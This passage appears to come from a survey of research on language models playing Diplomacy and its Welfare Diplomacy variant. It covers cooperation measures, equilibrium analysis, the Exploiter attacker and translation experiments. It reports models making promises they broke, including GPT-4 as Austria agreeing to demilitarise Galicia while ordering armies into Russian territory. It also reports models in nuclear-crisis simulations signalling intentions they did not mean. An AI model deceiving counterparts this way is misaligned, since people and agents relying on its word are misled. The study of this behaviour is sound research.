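For the comparison with models, the researchers took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games and had a model write one player's reply to the last message. They tested three models, Llama 3.1 8B, a version of it that learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, and Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The judge noted which tactics appeared in each reply, and the researchers divided by the number of sentences. Averaged over all phases, this gives eight numbers for a model, *m*, and eight for people, *h*. One of the measures of the difference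 is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (*m* · *h*) / (|*m*| × |*h*|)

The distance is zero when the tactics occur in the same proportions. If there were only two tactics, and people scored 0.6 for game moves and 0.2 for reassurance while a model scored 0.6 for game moves and 0 for reassurance, the distance would be about 0.05.

Magistral was the most similar to people. The reasoning version of Llama was the least similar, mainly because of how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models offered less reassurance and expressed fewer personal thoughts than people did.

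Part of that shortfall may come from how the scores are calculated. The judge records only whether a tactic occurs, and the researchers divide that by the number of sentences in the reply. A person who reassures an ally in a two-sentence message scores 0.5, while a model that gives the same reassurance in a six-sentence message scores 0.17. Longer replies therefore lower all eight scores. This has little effect on cosine distance, which compares proportions, but it does affect the study's other distance measure and its tactic-by-tactic comparison.

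The researchers then trained the models further on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the writer went on to gain centres. The models' messages became more like people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but still fell short in personal thoughts and reassurance. Nobody has shown that this makes the models better players. They wrote single replies and never played a game, so a friendly reply had no consequences for them and they never had to choose whether to act on it.

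### Seven copies with memories

Seven copies of the same model can produce very different games. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026), seven instances of Claude Opus 4.6 played a variant of Diplomacy set in China's Warring States period. The map has 27 supply centres, and a player needs 14 to win. After each game, every instance wrote down lessons it could consult in the next.

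Chan changed the instructions of only one player, the weak state of Han. In some games Han had to consult the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination, before giving its orders. In others it drew Tarot cards, read a scrambled version of the I Ching text, or just reflected on its position. Han never won, but the other states' results varied with Han's instructions. Yan won 7 of the 11 games in which Han only reflected. Qin won 5 of the 10 games with the Tarot and none of the 10 with the I Ching. Qi won 5 of the 10 with the scrambled text. Chan calculates that differences this large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand.

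That figure probably overstates the certainty. It was calculated as if the games were independent, but all the games under one set of instructions formed a single campaign in which the players remembered earlier games. If Yan won the first two games by chance and everybody drew lessons from that, the later games would have gone the same way. A second campaign with identical instructions might have had a different winner. Chan's follow-up also points towards memory, since the I Ching made no detectable difference to Han's decisions when there were no memories or opponents.

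A model's results can depend on its history with its opponents, even when the opponents are copies of itself, which is a concern for anyone reading leaderboards. Chan also found that Opus 4.6 played cautiously. In the games without divination, 44% of Han's orders were holds and only 4% supported another power's unit, which would make it a weak ally however peaceful it was.

### Leaderboards and claims in 2026

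CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* scores 15 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 60%, o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. The page does not list the number of games, the opponents or the scoring rule, so a gap of two or three points may mean nothing. It ranks models only by success, so a high score does not show whether a model kept its promises.

In late September 2026, the X account sensho claimed in a chart that Claude models lie most and GPT-6 Astra plays best without lying, but the claim is undocumented.

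## Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which all players can do well

The peaceful style that Every noticed in the Claude models loses games in standard Diplomacy, because a power that doesn't expand falls behind neighbours that do. The same style can do well in Welfare Diplomacy, a variant that Mukobi and colleagues presented in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They kept the map, the units and the private messages, but changed what players score points for.

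### Points for centres without units

In the standard game, the number of a power's units follows the number of its centres. In Welfare Diplomacy, a power may build or disband as it likes each winter, as long as it ends up with no more units than centres. It then earns Welfare Points:

points for the year = supply centres − units

A power with five centres and three units earns two points. The points add up from year to year, and a power keeps them even if it later loses its centres. The game stops after a fixed number of years, ten in most of the experiments, and holding 18 centres doesn't end it. There is no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible regardless of what the others collect.

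Mukobi and colleagues also considered a smaller change, in which an ordinary game stops after a fixed number of years and each player scores, say, the square root of their number of centres. A player with five centres would gain 0.21 by taking a sixth and lose 0.24 by dropping to four, so a war with equal chances of either result wouldn't be worth fighting. But the players could take the unowned centres and then leave their armies on the borders until the end, without trusting anyone. Deducting a point a year for each unit gives them a reason to disband their armies, which requires them to trust their neighbours.

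### When an attack pays

Suppose France and Italy each have five centres and no units, and three winters remain. Italy could build two units in the first winter, take two undefended French centres the next Fall, and disband both units in the second winter. France could ignore this, or build two units in the second winter and take its centres back.

| | First winter | Second winter | Third winter | Total |
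|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay disarmed: each power | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Italy attacks, France does nothing: Italy | 5 − 2 = 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Italy attacks, France does nothing: France | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Italy attacks, France rearms: Italy | 5 − 2 = 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Italy attacks, France rearms: France | 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 | 11 |

If France does nothing, Italy gains two points and France loses four. Together they end up with 28 points instead of 30 because Italy kept two units for one winter. So the war lowers their combined score, which a war in the standard game does not.

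An unanswered attack is more profitable in a longer game. Over T winters Italy earns 3 + 7 × (T − 1) points by attacking, compared with 5 × T for keeping the peace, so it gains 2T − 4. The gain is zero over two winters, two points over three and sixteen over ten.

If France rearms, Italy only breaks even. But in the three-winter game France gets 11 points either way, so Italy may reasonably doubt that France will rearm. With four winters, France gets 16 points by rearming and 14 by doing nothing, and with ten it gets 46 instead of 32. A longer game therefore also makes France more likely to rearm. Italy could keep its two units to guard what it took, but its seven centres would then bring in five points a year, the same as its original five did without any units.

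But France can build only in its home centres. If Italy took all three, France could never rearm, and only the other powers could punish Italy for the attack.

### Six players and a date for disarming

Mukobi and colleagues proved their results for a much simpler board with at least six players. Each player starts with one home centre and one unit. Each home centre borders one neutral centre, and all the neutral centres border one another. On the first turn, all players take the neutral centre beside their home centre, so each has two centres and one unit. They then stay where they are until the winter of an agreed year *k*, when they all disband their units.

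Each player earns one point a year before that winter and two points a year from then on. Over T years, this comes to

(*k* − 1) + 2 × (T − *k* + 1) = 2T − *k* + 1

In a ten-year game, each player earns 20 points if they disarm in the first winter and 11 if they wait until the last. Each year of delay lowers everyone's score by one point.

Waiting until the last winter to disarm takes almost no trust, because a lone unit can't take an occupied province. A player who disarms earlier depends on the others to punish anyone who cheats. The researchers show that disarming early can work for every date except *k* = T − 2, the third-last winter.

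Their proof tracks how many points a cheat is ahead of or behind a player who kept the agreement. The most dangerous cheat builds a second unit in the winter when everybody else disbands. With two centres and two units, it earns nothing that year and falls two points behind. The next year its units can take at most two more centres. If it then disbands both units, it earns four points instead of two and catches up. But the other players build units that same winter and retake their centres over the following years, so the cheat falls behind again. If it keeps units to protect its gains, it loses a point a year for each one. Mukobi and colleagues check the positions that can arise, and in all of them the other players can hold the cheat's final total to no more than it would have earned by keeping the agreement.

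The exception arises because punishment takes time. If everybody else disarms in the third-last winter, a cheat can earn 0, 3 and 4 points in the remaining years, a total of 7, while an honest player earns 6. The others could take the cheat's centres if they had another year, but the game ends first. Cheating in the second-last winter can at best match honest play, earning 0 and then 4 points instead of 2 and 2, and cheating in the last winter only loses points. Italy's attack in the three-winter example also comes in the third-last winter.

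This result is only a conjecture for the real map. On the small board, a player who has disarmed can build only one unit at a time, because it has one home centre, and one unit isn't enough for a profitable surprise attack. On the real map, six of the powers have three home centres and Russia has four, so a disarmed neighbour can become dangerous in a single winter. The analysis also covers only one player cheating at a time, but two neighbours on the real map could attack together.

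Another weakness that Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge is that punishers lose points, so they may prefer to stay disarmed when someone cheats. Each would rather someone else rearmed, as with the Sanctioning Agents of Kramár and colleagues. More forgiving punishment, which gives a cheat another chance, can earn a group more points, but only if its members can rebuild trust.

### Choosing between two kinds of peace

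Players who all want peace can still disagree about its terms. Mukobi and colleagues altered their small board so that two players share one neutral centre. The player who gets it earns two points a year and the other earns one, which comes to 20 points against 10 over ten years. Both outcomes are equilibria and neither leaves any points unused, but each player wants to be the one with two centres. If both keep trying to enter the shared centre, they bounce every turn and neither earns anything from it.

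The real map has the same problem in the Balkans, where Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy can all reach some of the four neutral centres (Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece). The problem would remain even if every power had perfect goodwill, because 34 centres can't be divided evenly among seven powers. In the ideal peace that Mukobi and colleagues programmed, every power gets five centres except Italy, which gets four.

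Before running their experiments, the researchers asked players on Diplomacy forums how people would play the variant. The players, who had not tried it, expected powers to arm and expand at first, as in the standard game, and to disband heavily only near the end, with some late betrayals. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven would agree early and keep to the agreement.

### Six models from 2023

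Language models played quite differently from this forecast. Mukobi and colleagues tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an earlier form of GPT-4 without the training that turns a model into an assistant; Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude Instant 1.2; and Meta's Llama 2 70B. All six date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. In each game, one model played all seven powers for ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. The researchers ran only five games per condition because most games used more than three million tokens (pieces of text) in prompts alone.

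On each of its turns, a model received the rules, summaries of its earlier conversations, the last three turns' orders and the state of the board. It wrote private reasoning first, then its planned orders, then its messages.

The researchers measured success by Nash welfare. If *u* is a power's average points per year, the version they report is

root Nash welfare = (*u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*₇)^(1/7)

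If all seven powers earn 4 points a year, root Nash welfare is 4. If six earn 4.5 and one earns 1, the average is still 4, but root Nash welfare falls to about 3.6. If one power earns nothing, it is zero, however well the others do. The ideal peace, in which all powers take their share of the neutral centres and disband their units in the first winter, gives about 4.84.

The researchers also tested a program that picks legal actions at random. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat it, with GPT-4 scoring highest. Claude Instant 1.2 came last. The other models may not be as bad as this suggests, because a random player presumably moves into neutral centres and disbands some units by accident. A model also scores zero if even one of its powers always keeps as many units as centres.

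Despite their low scores, most of the models did well on a separate measure of whether they could follow the rules, which averages the share of answers in the required format, the share of legal orders and the share of centres that some power owned. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 disarmed steadily, while Llama 2 captured no extra centres and went back and forth between building and disbanding. All the models ended up with fewer centres than they would have had under the ideal peace.

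In the five games that Mukobi and colleagues read closely, GPT-4's powers took neutral centres, soon began disbanding, and never rearmed. They hardly ever tried to enter occupied territory, and they didn't consider attacking anyone in their private reasoning. They barely bargained over centres. In one opening, Austria said it would move towards Serbia and Bulgaria. Turkey replied that it had planned to take Bulgaria, and Austria gave it up at once.

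### More messages, and mistranslated ones

The researchers then varied the number of message rounds per turn. Nash welfare dropped significantly when the models couldn't send messages, and it tended to rise with more rounds. The models' grasp of the rules stayed about the same, so confusion about the rules doesn't explain the drop. The extra messages probably caused the improvement, because the researchers set the number of rounds themselves, but they ran too few games per setting to measure its size precisely.

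More messages may help because the players agree on more, or because repeated greetings are reassuring. Games that Mohammed and colleagues ran in 2026 help separate these explanations. Random messages, which contained only a greeting, the sender's name, the turn and a random number, did less for welfare than real ones, so greetings alone weren't enough to produce the full benefit.

Their main experiment tested how accurate the messages need to be. Seven copies of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, played four-year games with five message rounds per phase. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey wrote in English. Germany, France and Austria shared another language, which was German, French or Arabic depending on the game. A translation model translated every message between the two groups. The researchers ran five games for each combination of five translation models and three languages, for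 a total of 75 games.

Translation had little effect on welfare but more on how often orders failed and how often units fought over the same province. These rates tended to be worse in Arabic and French than when everybody used one language, but they were better in German.

A standard automatic score for translation quality, COMETQE, was a poor guide to what happened in the game. Mohammed and colleagues counted several kinds of translation error and correlated them with that score and with the results:

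| What the translation model did | Cases | Correlation with quality score | Correlation with failed orders | Correlation with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a remark such as "here is the translation" | 2,142 | −0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Changed an abbreviation, such as one for a province | 2,216 | −0.45 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Turned "disarmament" into "armament" | 46 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Made an informal message formal | 323 | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

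The superfluous remarks greatly lowered the quality score but did no visible harm in the game. Replacing "disarmament" with its opposite barely affected the score but was associated with more conflicts. This makes sense, since a player can ignore a polite preamble but not the wrong province in a message.

The correlations are modest. A value of 0.34 means the error accounts for about 12% of the variation in conflicts, and the researchers stress that they haven't shown cause and effect. They found only 46 "armament" errors in 75 games, and the only example they print is in Arabic. If most of the others were also in Arabic, the correlation might partly reflect some other difficulty in the Arabic games.

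Replacing messages with noise lowered welfare, but garbling them hardly did. The seven copies of Gemma evidently needed messages conveying that the others intended peace, but not precise details. This fits players that already lean towards disarming and need only some encouragement.

### One attacker among peaceful players

Peace among copies of one model shows little about what would happen if somebody attacked. To test this, Mukobi and colleagues built a program called the Exploiter. They first tried prompting language models to take advantage of the others, but this worked much less well than using one of Anthony and colleagues' no-press programs to attack.

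The Exploiter begins by playing exactly as GPT-4 does, including sending friendly messages. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed, the no-press program takes over and conquers territory. When the Exploiter has more than ten centres, or only two years remain, GPT-4 takes over again, disbands the army and collects points.

The early promises of peace are an odd case in the terms used for Cicero. The victims are betrayed, but GPT-4 writes the promises with no plan to attack, and a different program then breaks them.

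A hypothetical example shows how this can raise a player's score. Suppose the Exploiter earns three points a year for three years, nothing during three years of conquest, and then eleven points a year for the last four years, when it has no units. Its total is 9 + 0 + 44 = 53. A player with five centres who disarmed in the first winter and was never attacked would have 50. GPT-4's powers earned less than that because they disarmed gradually.

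Mukobi and colleagues measured an Exploiter's gain as its points per year minus the average for the same power in five ordinary games. They tested five powers as single Exploiters and five pairs of powers that weren't neighbours. A single Exploiter could profit from the others' peacefulness. Pairs conquered more of the map but gained less by this measure, which for pairs counts only the less successful member. The two had to divide their conquests, and the program wasn't built to cooperate with a partner.

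The published figures for these gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers played one game per power or pair and reported the largest gain, which gives too much weight to a lucky game. This overestimate has little effect on their conclusion that a single attacker can profit, because the victims' own words show how little they resisted.

In one game, Germany was the Exploiter. By Spring 1905 it had taken an English home centre and built three new units. England, which had no units left, wrote in its private reasoning that it was heartened to see every power, including Germany, keeping to the non-aggression pacts. France had a single unit in Marseilles and sent Germany a message welcoming their "peaceful coexistence". That winter Austria noted that Germany's aggression was worrying but disbanded its only unit.

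In another game, France and Russia were both Exploiters. In Fall 1905, French units stood on Germany's border and Munich was empty. Germany noticed the threat but ordered all its units to hold as a sign of peace and trusted its allies to help, and France moved into Munich. A year later Russia had captured every Turkish centre, and Turkey reasoned that it had maximised its points by disbanding all its units.

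The models disarmed early, which is half of the strategy that Mukobi and colleagues proved stable, but they didn't rebuild, warn one another or seize the attacker's undefended centres. Without the threat of retaliation, peace lasts only until a player wants to attack.

### Cooperation, passivity or the prompt

High Nash welfare in self-play could come from players who agree on terms and keep them, players who would never attack anyone even without an agreement, or players who do what the instructions suggest, and the scores don't show which.

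Players can achieve much of the welfare of an ideal peace without coordinating. If seven programs never move, never write a message, and disband every unit in the first winter, six of them earn three points a year and Russia earns four. Their root Nash welfare is about 3.13, or 65% of the ideal peace. Only the remaining 35% requires players to take neutral centres and settle who gets which. Mukobi and colleagues compared their models with random play, but a baseline that disarms at home would show much better how much the models had coordinated.

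Some of GPT-4's play was certainly coordinated. Its powers spread out into neutral centres, announced their moves and gave way when they clashed. In a game by Mohammed and colleagues, Austria and Turkey went further and negotiated a peace. They divided the Balkans in 1901, with Serbia and Rumania for Austria and Bulgaria and Greece for Turkey. Each kept three units that winter, which gave both some protection while they talked about a "frozen border" and later disarmament.

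GPT-4 was also less peaceful under the standard game's scoring. Its powers took centres from one another much more often, and planned against players they were reassuring. In one case, Russia asked for a demilitarised zone in Galicia. Austria said it would comply by moving its army out, but it ordered that army into Ukraine, a Russian province, and a second army into Galicia. So GPT-4 was capable of aggression, although it still fought far less than people do.

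The change in behaviour could come from the new incentives or from the words describing them. The instructions for Welfare Diplomacy describe the points as investment in citizens' welfare. They also advise that a power with strong peaceful alliances "might do well to actively disband" some of its military, and give demilitarising a location as an example of a deal to propose. The models largely ignored a warning in the same instructions that a power needs some units to enforce agreements.

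To see how much the wording mattered, Mukobi and colleagues removed or changed eleven elements of the prompt, one at a time. One version renamed the points "Oppression Points" and described them as investment in controlling the citizens, without changing the arithmetic. Another cut the passage about balancing armies against points. They ran the full set on Claude Instant 1.2 to save money. Some changes raised the model's welfare, perhaps because a shorter prompt confused the model less, but none raised welfare to the level of random play.

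Claude Instant 1.2 was a poor choice for testing whether the prompt produces peaceful play, because the test needs a model that plays peacefully and this one had the lowest welfare to begin with. The researchers also tried some of the changes on Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, where welfare stayed the same or fell. This suggests that parts of the prompt were helping, but it doesn't show whether they explained the rules better or nudged the models towards peace.

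Such details also appear to matter in GovSim, another test of cooperation. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that an ethical prompt had improved models' cooperation mostly through its numerical instructions, not its moral principle.

On this evidence, the 2023 results look more like harmlessness than full cooperation. The powers played by GPT-4 could divide land and reassure each other, and messages helped them do so. But in the equilibrium analysis, a cooperative player also defends the agreement, and GPT-4's powers did nothing when someone broke it.

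### Later models

Current models may not play the same way. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took its Diplomacy prompts from Mukobi and colleagues and tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V2.5, in ten matches per scenario. It reports scores for general skills, pooled over several games. GPT-4o scored highest for team collaboration, with 34 out of 100, but that score combines Diplomacy with Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Tang and colleagues did not publish Nash welfare or run Exploiters, so their results can't be compared with those of 2023. They did observe that models often lost track of earlier events in long games, a weakness that adaptive opponents could exploit.

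Mohammed and colleagues measured Nash welfare with a 2026 model, but every player was a copy of that model, play lasted only four game years, and no game included an attacker.

Evidence from simpler games suggests that newer models differ greatly in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 standard games from game theory. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best predictor of a model's rate was which company made it. A Welfare Diplomacy result for one company's model may therefore not hold for another's.

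The trusting behaviour of 2023 may have been typical of models at the time. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* cites a finding by Fontana and colleagues that earlier models were more forgiving than people and slower to retaliate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they can reason at length first. In these games each player does better by defecting, but all do better if nobody defects. A one-shot game offers no later chance to punish or reward, though, so a model that defects there could still keep a ten-year peace.

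The setting matters as well. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that in simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash signalled intentions they didn't mean to follow, without being prompted to deceive. Leading one side in a nuclear confrontation is a very different role from looking after citizens' welfare.

A less trusting model might disarm later than GPT-4 and score lower in self-play, but lose much less to an Exploiter. Researchers rerunning the 2023 experiments on current models would therefore need to measure both self-play scores and losses to an Exploiter, and count how often the victims and their neighbours rebuild after an attack.
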